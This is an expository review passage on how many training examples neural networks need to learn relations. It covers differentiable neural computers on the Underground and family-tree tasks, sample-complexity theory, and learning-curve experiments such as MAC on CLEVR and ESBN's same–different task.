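The network trained on graphs that a computer generated by scattering points on a square and connecting each to a few of its nearest neighbours. It never trained on the Underground. Each training example was a whole graph with its questions and answers.

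The examples followed a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult lessons. For journeys, later lessons had more points, more connections per point or more steps. The network moved to the next lesson once it solved 90% of the current one. A tenth of its examples came from earlier lessons, because it otherwise tended to get worse at those lessons. Graves and colleagues found a curriculum essential in all their experiments except bAbI, the set of short stories with questions.

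The loss depended only on the answer. The network gave each triple in the answer as nine digits, three per label, and the loss was the sum of −log p over the correct digits. No term rewarded storing a fact in a sensible place or forming a useful key. The network had to learn both by gradient descent, with errors in the digits propagated back through all the reads and writes that produced them.

DNCs averaged 98.8% accuracy on the last lesson after about a million training examples. Graves and colleagues give the same figure for random seven-step journeys on the Underground. The best LSTM from an extensive search over settings never completed the first lesson and was only 37% accurate after almost two million examples.

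The network trained on a million graphs, which is a lot for a procedure that a programmer could write in a few lines. These examples taught it how to use maps in general rather than the contents of any particular map. Once trained, it stored the Underground map from 84 triples, each shown once, without any change to its weights. A DNC can therefore learn new facts from a single presentation, even though learning how to use them takes a very large number of examples. Graves and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data, so the experiment doesn't establish how many fewer examples would have been enough.

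### Shortest paths and the planner's help

Finding a shortest route is harder than following directions. The question contains only the start and the destination, as in (Moorgate, _, Piccadilly Circus). The network then has a planning phase of ten time steps without input, after which it gives the route one connection at a time.

The network had help with this task. The training program restricted its output to connections that leave the current station, so every move was legal. During training, an optimal planner also made some of the moves. A network trained only on perfect routes never learns what to do after a wrong turn, and one that makes every move itself may be off course most of the time at first. Mixing the two exposes the network to its own mistakes, while the planner recalculates the best next move from wherever the network has ended up.

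The trained network found a shortest route in 55.3% of all four-step shortest-path problems on the Underground. A route with one extra stop counted as wrong, so the network reached the destination more often than that. Its score was still far below its result for following directions.

Ten planning steps may be too few. Larger maps take longer to search, but the DNC had ten steps for every map. Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024), in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, trained some DNCs with ten steps and others with more steps for larger graphs, using graphs of up to 75 connections. On graphs larger than any in training, the networks with ten steps did poorly, while those whose steps increased with graph size did much better for about the same amount of training computation.

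The two kinds of network also behaved differently when the researchers changed the number of planning steps after training. Networks trained with ten steps worked only when given between about five and fifteen. The better networks reached an answer and held it in memory until it was time to respond, so extra steps did little harm. This behavior looks more like a general search procedure. Shamshoum and colleagues did not repeat the Underground test, so whether more planning would have improved on 55.3% is a guess.

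### Four hundred hidden relations

In the family-tree task, the network had to learn what relations mean as well as how to follow them. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016), a short account for general readers, gives the example question "Who is Freya's maternal great uncle?" The network received 54 triples about an invented family, none of which mentioned great uncles. For example, the triple (Charlotte, Alan, Father) means that Charlotte's father is Alan.

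Before training, the designers chose 400 sequences of connections, 100 each of two, three, four and five steps, and labelled each sequence with a number. One route to a maternal great uncle is mother, mother, mother, son, which leads up to a great-grandmother and down to her son. The network received only the labels. Each question gave a starting person and a label, as in (Freya, _, MaternalGreatUncle), and after ten planning steps the network had to fill in the blank with Fergus.

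The network could learn what a label meant only from its errors. A single example isn't enough to show the meaning, because several routes may connect the same two people, but over many graphs only the right sequence leads to the right answer every time. This worked because the 400 labels kept their meanings throughout training, while the names and connections changed from graph to graph.

The network stores the facts about Freya's family in its memory and discards them when it moves on to the next graph. Only the weights carry over from one graph to another, so they must hold the meaning of "maternal great uncle". To add a 401st relation, one would have to train the network further, whereas in an ILP system one would add a rule to the program.

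On the family tree, the network correctly answered 81.8% of the questions about four-step relations. It had trained on random graphs with the same labels, not on families, so it was applying relations from its training to new people. Ten basic connections give 100 possible two-step sequences, and the network trained on all of them. They give 10,000 possible four-step sequences, but the network trained on only 100 of these, and the test did not cover the other 9,900.

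The network's "maternal great uncle" is also narrower than the English term. Each label stands for one fixed route through the family tree, but a maternal great uncle can be a brother of the mother's mother or of the mother's father. A logic program would cover both by using "parent" for the second step. The tree's labels include "Son1", which suggests that a second son would have needed a different route.

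### Moving blocks for a reward

All the tasks so far came with correct answers. To test whether a DNC could learn without them, Graves and colleagues designed a puzzle with up to six numbered blocks on a 3 × 3 board. The network received up to ten goals, each with a letter and up to six conditions, such as "block 6 below block 2" or "block 4 left of block 1". It received the letter of the goal to carry out only after it had been given all the goals.

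The network was trained with reinforcement learning, so it received a score for its moves but was never shown the right ones. The score was the number of conditions met, minus a small penalty for impossible moves and another penalty for reaching the goal and then undoing it. A second DNC learned to predict the score, and training made a move more likely if it led to a higher score than predicted.

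Graves and colleagues trained 20 networks of each kind, and only DNCs completed the curriculum. The best of them solved a large share of the problems in the minimum number of moves. In a separate analysis, a simple classifier could usually predict a network's first move from the contents of its memory many steps before the network made it. The relations are only the positions of neighbouring blocks, but the DNC learned to store and retrieve them when trained on a score alone.

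Wayne and Graves describe the DNC as a machine that can organise facts and use them to solve problems "without prior programming". Nobody wrote procedures for the individual tasks, but the designers built in lookup, links and allocation, and arranged the training lessons. For shortest paths, they also added a planner.

### Good runs and average runs

On bAbI, a DNC trained on all 20 tasks together had a mean error of 3.8% and failed two tasks. The best earlier system trained this way had a mean error of 7.5% and failed six. The DNC read the stories word by word, without having them divided into sentences beforehand.

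The 3.8% error comes from the best of 20 networks, which the researchers chose by its results on validation questions. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control*, list the average error from the same paper as the 3.8%, and it is more than four times as high. They also trained DNCs themselves, as did Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*. The table gives the mean error on bAbI in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs.

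| System | Best run | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Rae and colleagues | 28.0 | 28.7 ± 0.5 |
| Neural Turing machine, Rae and colleagues | 17.5 | 26.6 ± 3.7 |
| DNC, Graves and colleagues | 3.8 | 16.7 ± 7.6 |
| DNC, Rae and colleagues | 5.2 | 12.8 ± 4.7 |
| DNC, Csordás and Schmidhuber | not given | 16.9 ± 5.2 |

The average DNC is still much better than the average LSTM, so the design does help, but the result of any one training run depends heavily on the random numbers it starts from. Results vary most on path finding, the bAbI task closest to the Underground questions. The original DNCs had an average error of 64.6% on it, with a standard deviation of 37.4 points, so some runs must have learned the task and others hardly at all.

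If only a few networks in twenty learn a task, the training needed to get a good one includes the failed runs. These runs reuse the same data, so they add presentations and computation but no new examples.

Graves and colleagues conclude that DNCs can solve tasks "inaccessible to neural networks without external read–write memory". This turned out to be wrong for bAbI, where the recurrent relational network, which has no such memory, later passed all 20 tasks in most of its runs. In the graph experiments, they compared the DNC only with an LSTM.

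### Faults in the addressing

Part of the DNC's unreliability comes from three flaws in how it finds memory locations, which Csordás and Schmidhuber identified by examining the internal activity of trained networks.

The content lookup compares the key with the entire row, including the part that the network is retrieving, so the correct fact in the simplified Underground calculation scores 0.82 instead of 1. A longer unknown part lowers the score and flattens the weights. The proposed remedy is a mask, a list of numbers from the controller that removes the unknown part from both the key and the row before the comparison.

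Releasing a location lowers its usage value but doesn't erase its contents. A later search can then find an outdated entry alongside the current one, with nothing to tell them apart. The improved version erases a location's contents when it releases the location.

Following the links can also spread weight to the wrong locations. If each step keeps only 90% of the weight on the right location, less than half is left there after seven steps. In one experiment with repeated copying, the network had practically stopped using its links and relied on content lookup instead. It used the links again when Csordás and Schmidhuber added a step that sharpens the weights by raising them to a power and rescaling them.

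With the mask and the wiping, the average error on bAbI fell from 16.9% to 9.5%, and results varied much less between runs. Adding the sharpening raised the error to 11.0%. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspect that the stories rarely require reading the memory in the order it was written, since the sentences between two relevant facts may be irrelevant to the question.

Enlarging the memory causes another problem. When Shamshoum and colleagues expanded a network's memory from 200 to 1,000 locations on the shortest-path task, its accuracy fell to almost zero, even on small graphs. Graves and colleagues, however, had found that a DNC tested on journeys with more memory than it had in training could use the extra space for larger graphs. They took this as support for scaling up without retraining.

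The softmax is the likely cause. Suppose β is 8, one row matches the key perfectly and all the others have a similarity of 0. With 200 rows, the matching row gets 94% of the weight, but with 1,000 it gets only 75%, because the small weights of the others add up. Shamshoum and colleagues divided β by 0.65 to compensate, which in this example raises the 75% to over 99%. With that correction, their network handled much larger graphs than before.

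### The cost of a large memory

The link matrix grows with the square of the number of memory locations. Graves and colleagues used at most 512 locations, which need 262,144 entries, and a million locations would need a trillion. The computation for lookup by content grows more slowly, but each lookup still compares the key with every row at every step. During training, calculating the gradients in the straightforward way also requires a copy of the whole memory for each time step.

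Rae and colleagues avoided most of this with sparse access. Each head reads only the few rows most similar to the key, typically four or eight, and gives all others a weight of exactly zero. An index finds these rows without searching the whole memory. The network writes either to the rows it has just read or to the row it has gone longest without using. During training, the program stores only the few changes made at each step and undoes them in reverse order when it calculates the gradients.

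The memory needed to train a neural Turing machine with 64,000 locations on sequences of 100 steps dropped from 29 gigabytes to about 8 megabytes. A sparse DNC, which also keeps only a few links per location, was about 440 times faster than an ordinary one at 2,048 locations and used about 240 times less memory. The researchers could not run larger comparisons because the ordinary DNC no longer fitted on their machine.

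On bAbI, the sparse DNC had an average error of 6.4%, half that of the ordinary DNC in the same experiments, even though the gradient reaches only a handful of rows. Its best run failed only one task. On several list tasks, sparse access needed about as many examples as full access, so it saves computation but not data.

### After the transformer

Transformers have since become far more common than networks with a separate memory, partly because they are faster to train. A DNC must finish each read before deciding on the next, while a transformer processes all the tokens of its training text in parallel. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (Faria and Candido Junior, 2026) describes a version of the neural Turing machine, the DNC's predecessor, that trains up to ten times faster. It solved all the test problems perfectly, including sequences longer than those in training. The problems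 involved arithmetic, memorising and keeping track of a state, but no relations between objects.

To get this speed, they removed lookup by content and made the heads' movements depend only on the current input. In the Underground example, the network has to use the station it has just read as part of the next key. Their design cannot do this, at least within a single layer, so its good results may not carry over to relational questions.

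*Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* trained networks to imitate the intermediate steps of known graph algorithms as well as their results. This gives the network much more information per graph than the DNC got from its loss on the answer, but the algorithm must already be known. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) describes this work as part of a shift towards explicit execution.

Transformers also resemble DNCs, since self-attention is essentially a lookup by content. In *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers*, Tang and Xie (2026) argue that a transformer layer is exactly a DNC whose memory entries cannot be changed once written and whose controller keeps no running summary.

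The equivalence they prove isn't exact, because their formula scores each key against the stored values, whereas real attention scores a query against separate keys and then retrieves the values that belong to them. A DNC with Csordás and Schmidhuber's mask comes closer, because it can search by one part of a row and read another. The comparison still helps show that transformers left out erasing, allocation and links that record the order of writing. A transformer can still follow a chain of facts if one layer finds Green Park and a later layer uses it to find Oxford Circus. In a single pass, the number of layers limits how many lookups can depend on one another, much as the number of planning steps does in a DNC.

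## What theory says about the number of examples needed

Researchers have proved bounds on the number of training examples that symbolic learners, perceptrons, graph networks and transformers need. The designers of the relation network and the DNC did not test how many their networks needed.

Most of these proofs are about sample complexity, the smallest number m of independent random training examples for which the learner's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the largest share of new items that the learner may get wrong, and δ is the largest allowed chance that an unhelpful training set makes it do worse than this. The guarantee applies only to new items from the same source as the training examples, so it does not cover larger families or longer chains than those in training.

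### Choosing from a list of rules

Suppose a learner has a finite list H of |H| candidate rules, one of which is correct, and returns any rule that fits all its training examples. A rule with an error above ε fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε. It fits m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule on the list survives is therefore below |H| e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ gives the standard bound

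m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For rules of the form target(X, Y) ← p(X, Z), q(Z, Y), where p and q can be any known relations, three known relations give 9 candidate rules and a thousand give a million. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 104 examples for 9 rules and about 337 for a million. The number of candidate rules grows more than 100,000-fold, but the number of examples only a little more than triples, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules.

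These numbers are sufficient but often not necessary. Evans and Grefenstette's "grandparent" problem had only 81 labelled pairs, and their system solved it.

One reason is that the bound assumes random examples, which are often uninformative. In that family, the rules "exactly two generations above" and "at least two generations above" differ on only 6 of the 81 pairs. A learner that draws pairs at random needs 39 of them for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of those six. A teacher can rule out "at least two" with one negative example, (a, h), since a is h's great-grandfather. If every chosen example eliminates half the remaining rules, 4 examples are enough to identify the right rule among 9, and 20 are enough for a million.

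A preference for short rules also helps, but only if the correct rule is short. Suppose the learner tries rules from shortest to longest and stops at the first one that fits. If the correct rule is ninth on the list, the learner can go wrong only by stopping at one of the eight before it, so 104 examples are enough even if the list never ends.

Background knowledge shortens the list of candidate rules before any examples are seen. Under the bound, going from a million rules to nine removes only about two thirds of the examples needed. Background knowledge may help more by making the correct rule short. For example, defining "grandparent" takes one rule if "parent" is available, but four if only "father" and "mother" are, one for each combination.

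### Counting what a network can compute

The same bound applies to a neural network, but the result is almost useless. A network with a million 32-bit weights can compute at most 2^32,000,000 different functions, which gives a bound of about 444 million examples. The bound treats all functions that fit the data as equally likely outcomes of training, although gradient descent may strongly favour some of them.

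A better measure is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs for which a network can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The number of examples needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to it. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that for transformers with W weights, L layers and inputs of T tokens, the VC dimension is at most of order L W log(TW). It also constructs transformers that nearly reach this limit. Doubling the number of weights therefore slightly more than doubles the number of examples needed in the worst case, while doubling the input length hardly changes it. The paper assumes a version of attention in which each token attends only to the highest-scoring tokens, and it doesn't address whether training can find the right weights.

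The lower bound means that some tasks a transformer can perform require a very large number of examples. It holds for every learner, neural or symbolic, that knows only that the answer is some function such a transformer can compute, so it supports the critics less than it may seem to. A class with so many functions contains some that are hard to learn, but the proof gives no reason to think that "grandparent" is one of them.

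### Algorithmic alignment

Which tasks a network finds easy depends on how it is built. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) study graph networks, in which objects exchange messages over one or more rounds (a relation network is close to a graph network with one round). They prove that a large enough perceptron can represent anything a graph network can, so when the perceptron does worse on new examples, the cause must be what it learns from the data. In *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, Jegelka (2022) likewise separates what a network can represent from how well it generalises from N samples.

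Xu and colleagues' explanation is algorithmic alignment. Suppose an algorithm solves the task, and one can assign a step of it to each of the network's n modules so that the network as a whole carries out the algorithm. The alignment value M is n times the sample complexity of the hardest step. Their theorem states that, under certain assumptions, M examples are enough to learn the whole task. A network therefore needs few examples if each of its modules has only a simple step to learn. (Their definition of sample complexity is slightly unusual. δ is the share of new inputs on which the output is off by more than ε, rather than the chance of an unhelpful training set.)

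Their worked example is the sum of squared differences between all pairs of objects:

g(S) = Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)²

For a very wide two-layer perceptron, they use an existing bound for functions that are sums of terms α(β·x)ᵖ. The number of examples is at most of order

(Σ p |α| ‖β‖ᵖ + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where ‖β‖ is the length of the vector β. A single squared difference has α = 1, p = 2 and β = (1, −1), so ‖β‖² is 2 and the term contributes 2 × 2 = 4. A network with a shared pairwise function has to learn only this one term, however many objects there are. A plain perceptron that receives all ℓ objects at once has to learn a separate term for every ordered pair, which contributes about 4ℓ². Its bound is therefore of order ℓ² times larger, or about 100 times for ten objects.

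The factor of 100 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Setting δ = 0.05 in log(1/δ) and leaving out the ten pairs of an object with itself gives a ratio of 363 to 7, or about 52. Still, the analysis provides a formula to support the argument that Santoro and colleagues made in words.

The assumptions weaken the result considerably. The proof assumes that the modules are trained one after another, each with correct labels for its own step. The pairwise module is therefore trained on the squared difference for individual pairs, whereas the perceptron is trained only on the total. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are not available in practice, and they leave to future work the theory of ordinary training, which uses labels only for the final answer.

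Both figures are also upper bounds. A perceptron might need far fewer examples than its bound, which would make the real advantage of sharing smaller. Dudzik and Veličković (2022) add in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* that the result holds in the neural tangent kernel regime, where networks are so wide that their internal features hardly change during training. Networks whose features do change can need much less data, as the simpler task below shows.

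### Four tasks of increasing difficulty

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on four tasks, using ordinary training without labels for intermediate steps. They tuned every network until it fitted its training set perfectly, so differences in test accuracy reflect how well the networks generalised. Besides perceptrons and graph networks, they tested Deep Sets, which process each object separately with one perceptron, add up the results and pass the total to a second perceptron. Each training example is a complete set of objects with its answer.

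| Task | Training examples | Generalised | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in value between the most and least valuable of 25 treasures | 50,000 | Deep Sets (96%), graph networks | Perceptron (9%) |
| Colours of the two treasures furthest apart | 60,000 | Graph networks (over 90%) | Deep Sets (21%) |
| Lowest cost of reaching and defeating a given monster | 200,000 | Graph networks with four rounds (94%) or seven (95%) | Graph networks with fewer rounds, Deep Sets, perceptron |
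| Whether some of six numbers add up to zero | 40,000 | Network built to check every subset (98%) | All the others, including graph networks |

In the first task, the perceptron's accuracy rose from 9% to 100% when the researchers sorted the treasures by value, which reduced the task to subtracting the first value from the last. The network type and the treasures were unchanged, so the improvement came entirely from input that better fit what a perceptron learns easily.

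Deep Sets fail at the second task because distances cannot be written as a sum of contributions from single objects. If some function f satisfied f(x) + f(y) = distance(x, y) for all x and y, then f(x) + f(x) would be zero, because an object's distance from itself is zero. So f would be zero everywhere, and so would every distance.

The third task is a shortest-path problem in which the network also has to learn what each move costs. A standard solution, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, repeats one update:

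new distance to u = minimum over v of (distance to v + cost from v to u)

This is an example of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller problems. A round of messages in a graph network has the same form as a dynamic programming update, so the network's modules need to learn only that update, while a perceptron has to learn the whole loop. Four rounds were enough for routes of up to seven stops, which Xu and colleagues explain with a version of the algorithm that searches from both ends and meets in the middle.

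The subset-sum result needs more caution. Xu and colleagues predicted that graph networks would fail because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly, and they write that dynamic programming cannot solve it. But NP-hardness gives little reason to expect failure on six numbers, which have only 63 non-empty subsets. Dynamic programming can also solve the problem for small whole numbers by tracking which totals are reachable, and six numbers between −200 and 200 have at most 2,401 possible totals. A better explanation for the failure is that dynamic programming needs a state for every total, while a graph network has one for every object. The network that succeeded runs the same small module on every subset. This fits the task very well, but for 30 numbers the network would have to check over a billion subsets.

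All four results agree with the theory's predictions. However, except for a learning curve in the monster task, each comes from a single training set size. The results therefore show which networks generalised at that size, but not how many examples the others would have needed.

Dudzik and Veličković also point out that the original paper shows the link with dynamic programming on only one algorithm, Bellman–Ford, and that later researchers often had to adapt their graph networks to each kind of algorithm. Part of the difficulty is that dynamic programming often works with minimums and sums, while the networks multiply and add.

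The earlier guarantees mainly cover inputs like those in training, but *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) proves that graph networks can learn shortest paths and several other algorithms from a finite set of small graphs and then work on graphs of any size. For every possible input, the training set must contain a graph close to it, by a suitable measure of distance between graphs. A penalty during training keeps the network's output from changing much more sharply than the correct answer does. The network's output on a new graph is then close to its output on the nearest training graph. That output is close to the correct answer for the training graph, which is close to the correct answer for the new graph. Someone has to choose the training graphs carefully, much like the teacher who picks (a, h), and the theorem does not ensure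 that a random sample of the same size would work.

### Symbols that never appeared in training

A logical rule applies to names the learner has never seen. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies whether a network can learn to apply rules this way. In its template tasks, the label depends only on the pattern of symbols. The simplest task has two templates, αα ("same") and αβ ("different"). A network might train on AA, BB, AB and BA, and then have to classify CC and CD.

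They prove that if each symbol has its own input position, a perceptron trained in the usual ways fails at this no matter how many examples it gets. Under a simplified model of training, such a network measures the similarity of two strings by how many positions match. Neither CC nor CD matches any training string in any position, so the network has no basis for telling them apart.

Attention compares the symbols within a string with one another. In CC the two symbols match and in CD they do not, whatever the symbols are. For transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the error on unseen symbols is, with high probability, at most

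C √(log(1/δ)/n) + C √(1/ρ)

where n is the number of training examples and ρ measures the variety of symbols. In the same–different task with k equally common symbols, ρ is k/2. Both n and ρ must grow for the bound to approach zero, so a million examples made from ten symbols would not be enough. The constant C depends on the task and has no stated value, so the formula cannot supply an actual number of examples. The proof also trains only the transformer's last layer and leaves the others at their random starting values.

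In the paper's experiments, transformers learned such tasks but needed surprisingly many examples for such simple problems. Adding one trainable number to each attention head, which makes it easier to detect that two tokens are identical, cut the number of examples needed by about a factor of ten. Copying a symbol never seen in training is harder. The paper proves that large transformers fail to learn this, at least early in training, and that adding one more trainable number per head fixes the problem.

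The negative result for perceptrons depends on how the symbols are encoded. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, represented each symbol as a random vector of d numbers, so that all symbols share the same input weights. A perceptron with four hidden units can then solve the task by computing

|sum of both vectors' entries| − ρ |difference between the two vectors' sums|

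where ρ is now just a large positive number. If the vectors are identical, the second term is zero and the output is positive. If they are different, the two absolute values are equally large on average, and the factor ρ usually makes the output negative. With ρ = 10, this happens 94% of the time.

How much data a perceptron needs to find such a solution depends on how much its internal features change in training. Tong and Pehlevan estimate that if the features change a lot, accuracy on new symbols is about 91% after training on 3 symbols and 97.5% after 5, whatever the value of d. The estimate is heuristic but matches their simulations well. They also prove that if the features hardly change, the number of symbols needed grows no faster than d². These are counts of distinct symbols, not training examples, and five symbols already make 25 ordered pairs.

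The alignment bounds assume that features hardly change during training, so they may greatly overestimate how many examples a well-trained perceptron needs. For the same–different task, the requirement can range from about five symbols to more data than anyone could supply, depending on the encoding and the training method.

### Chains of two steps

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for tasks with two linked steps. The network receives three tokens, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and must output f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ and f₂ are random tables. It never sees the intermediate result, f₁(x₁, x₂). The bound applies to learners that only match patterns. Such a learner treats two pairs (x₁, x₂) as interchangeable once it has seen them give the same output for at least k shared values of x₃, and has never seen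 them give different outputs for the same x₃.

For n possible tokens, this learner needs about nᶜ examples to get every new combination of familiar steps right, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. With k = 2, c is 2.25, so doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as many examples. Transformers trained on the task had a measured exponent of 2.26, which stayed the same when Chang and colleagues increased the number of weights from 68 million to 1.5 billion. Also training on the intermediate results reduced the amount of data needed.

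Most of this steep requirement comes from the task. Each table has n² unrelated entries, so any learner, including a symbolic one, needs on the order of n² examples to learn them. With k = 2, matching patterns multiplies this by about n^0.25, which is only 2.7 for 50 tokens, ignoring constants and logarithms. "Grandparent" is different because it uses the same relation, "parent", twice. Chang and colleagues treat reusing an operation as a separate way to generalise, and their bound doesn't cover it.

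According to the theory, the number of examples needed depends on how well the learner's built-in assumptions fit the task. Gradient descent does not by itself make that number large, and none of these results supports the general claim that neural networks need large training sets to learn relations. ∂ILP, for example, uses gradient descent to choose among logical rules. If it has nine candidate rules and selects one that fits the examples, the bound of 104 also applies to it.

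## Experiments that vary the number of training examples

An experiment can measure how many examples one network needs for one task, whereas a bound covers a whole class of tasks. Researchers train the same network from scratch on training sets of different sizes, keeping the task and the test questions fixed. They then plot its accuracy against the number of training examples to get a learning curve.

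A benchmark score, such as the relation network's 95.5% on CLEVR, is a single point on a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Curves for two networks show how many examples each needed to reach a given accuracy. Many papers also use "learning curve" for a plot of accuracy against training time, which reflects how many times examples were presented to the network, not how many different examples there were.

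### CLEVR with fewer questions

Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, measured how accuracy on CLEVR depends on the number of training questions. Their network, MAC (memory, attention and composition), answers a question in twelve steps. At each step it selects the words that matter next, finds the part of the picture they refer to, and combines the information there with its result so far. On one question, its attention moved from a green ball to a red cylinder on the ball's left and then to a yellow cylinder, which was the order needed to answer the question.

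MAC and three earlier networks were trained on random subsets of the questions. One of the earlier networks also received the program behind each training question as an extra label. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Share of the questions | Number of questions | MAC | Earlier networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 700,000 | 98.9 | 73.2 to 97.7 (as published) |
| 50% | 350,000 | 97.6 | 70 to 93 |
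| 25% | 175,000 | 94.3 | 50 to 77 |
| 10% | 70,000 | 85.5 | 49.0 to 54.9 |

When both networks are trained on all the questions, FiLM, the best of the earlier networks, scores 1.2 points below MAC. When they are trained on a tenth of the questions, FiLM scores at least 30 points below MAC and not far above the 42% it would get by always giving the most common answer for each type of question. Two networks with almost the same benchmark score can therefore need very different amounts of data.

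In the table, MAC was 85.5% accurate with 70,000 training questions. The best earlier result was 77% with 175,000 questions and 93% with 350,000, so matching MAC would have taken between 2.5 and 5 times as many questions.

MAC achieves part of this saving by keeping its current step in the question separate from what it has found in the picture. When Hudson and Manning merged the two into one running summary, accuracy with all the data fell by about 5 points, to 93.75%. With a tenth of the data, the same change reduced accuracy by 20.2%.

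This experiment has no curves for the relation network, so it doesn't settle how much data that network needs. In a comparison of training times, MAC reached about the same accuracy after 3 passes over the questions as the relation network did after 125. Both networks used the full training set, so this shows only that MAC needed fewer passes over the same examples. MAC also had an advantage because it received image features from a pretrained network, while the relation network learned from raw pixels.

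Building more of the task into a model further reduces the number of training examples it needs. The system in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) turns each question into a small program and runs it on the objects in the picture, with operations such as counting supplied in advance. It needed less data than MAC, which also has to learn how to count.

### People with twenty examples

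Whether 70,000 questions is a lot depends on the comparison, and critics of neural networks often compare the networks with people. In *A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning*, Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues (2022) gave people and neural networks the same puzzles. Each puzzle has four pictures of randomly drawn outlines. Three follow a rule, and the task is to pick the one that breaks it. Nine basic rules each concern a single property, such as size, position or whether one outline lies inside another, and another 94 rules combine these.

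People worked on 45 of the 103 rules, with 20 puzzles for each. The networks trained on all 103 rules together, with between 20 and 1,000 puzzles per rule. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 45 rules. Guessing gets 25%.

| Learner | 20 puzzles per rule | 1,000 puzzles per rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78.7 | not tested |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional), pretrained | 45.7 | 78.3 |
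| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 57.9 |
| ViT-small (transformer), pretrained | 38.7 | 60.3 |
| ViT-small | 29.3 | 32.7 |
| WReN, based on the relation network | 27.5 | 42.4 |

Zerroug and colleagues conclude that even the best pretrained network needs 50 times as many examples as people to reach the same accuracy. The gap is large, but the exact factor is uncertain. The 21 participants attempted six rules each, so on average fewer than three people attempted any given rule. The network's 1,000 examples are also a count per rule, and it trained on 103,000 puzzles in total.

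People also had a lifetime of visual experience that the networks lacked. To compensate, the researchers pretrained some networks on a million pictures from the puzzles, without answers. For a ResNet-50, this replaced about four fifths of the labelled puzzles. Across all 103 rules, the pretrained network was 59.5% accurate with 200 puzzles per rule, while the same network without pretraining needed 1,000 to reach 59.2%.

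Besides visual experience, people already have concepts such as "inside" and "the same size". Most networks did better on a combined rule if they had first learned its component rules, which suggests that part of the human advantage comes from knowing the components beforehand.

WReN, which uses the relation network's pairwise design, did worse than a plain ResNet-50, probably because recognising the outlines is as hard as comparing them. Trained on 1,000 puzzles per rule, SCL, another network built for reasoning, improved from 44.9% to 64.1% when the researchers gave it a stronger visual component. More data also helped, and the pretrained ResNet-50 reached 93.1% on the full set of rules with 10,000 puzzles per rule.

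### The relational bottleneck

In a relation network, the learned function g receives both objects of a pair and can pass on any information about them, so the answer may come to depend on what the training objects happened to look like. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews a family of networks that prevent this by giving their later layers only the relations between objects. The simplest form of the method has three steps.

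1. An encoder φ turns each object, such as a picture of a shape, into a vector.
2. The network computes the dot product of every pair of vectors, Rᵢⱼ = ⟨φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)⟩, which measures how similar the two objects are.
3. The later layers receive only the table of these numbers and learn which tables go with which answers.

Suppose the task is to decide whether two shapes are the same or different, and the training pictures contain only squares and circles. The encoder turns a square into (1, 0) and a circle into (0, 1). Two shapes of the same kind have a similarity of 1, and a square and a circle have a similarity of 0. The later layers only need to learn a cut-off, such as answering "same" when the similarity is above 0.5.

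When the network receives a star and a moon for the first time, the encoder turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.96, −0.28). Two stars have a similarity of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the answer is "same". A star and a moon have a similarity of 0.576 − 0.224 = 0.352, so the answer is "different". Without the bottleneck, the later layers would have trained only on zeros and ones, so their response to 0.6, 0.8, 0.96 and −0.28 could be anything.

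The encoder still has to give new shapes sufficiently different vectors. If it encoded the moon as (0.8, 0.6), the similarity would be 0.96 and the network would wrongly answer "same". The example also relies on all vectors having length 1. Otherwise, a short vector can have a larger dot product with a long vector than with itself.

### Learning "same" from four examples

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, built the bottleneck into a memory with two columns. Their emergent symbol binding network (ESBN) has an LSTM as its controller, like the DNC. For each picture in a sequence, one column stores the picture's vector and the other stores a tag that the controller writes. When the next picture arrives, the network compares its vector with the stored ones and sends the controller the tags of the best matches and a number for how good the match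 is. The controller never receives the vectors. In an ABA sequence, the network retrieves the first picture's tag when the third picture arrives, whatever A and B look like.

The problems used pictures of 100 written characters. The researchers trained each network on some of the characters and tested it on the others, except in the first row of the table, where training and test problems used the same characters. The table shows the percentage accuracy on "same or different" problems.

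| Characters in training | Training problems | ESBN | Transformer | Relation network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18,810 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 4,900 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 420 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 69.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 54.8 |

With two characters, the only training problems are AA, BB, AB and BA. ESBN learned to distinguish "same" from "different" from these four problems, each shown 100 times, and made no errors on problems with 98 new characters.

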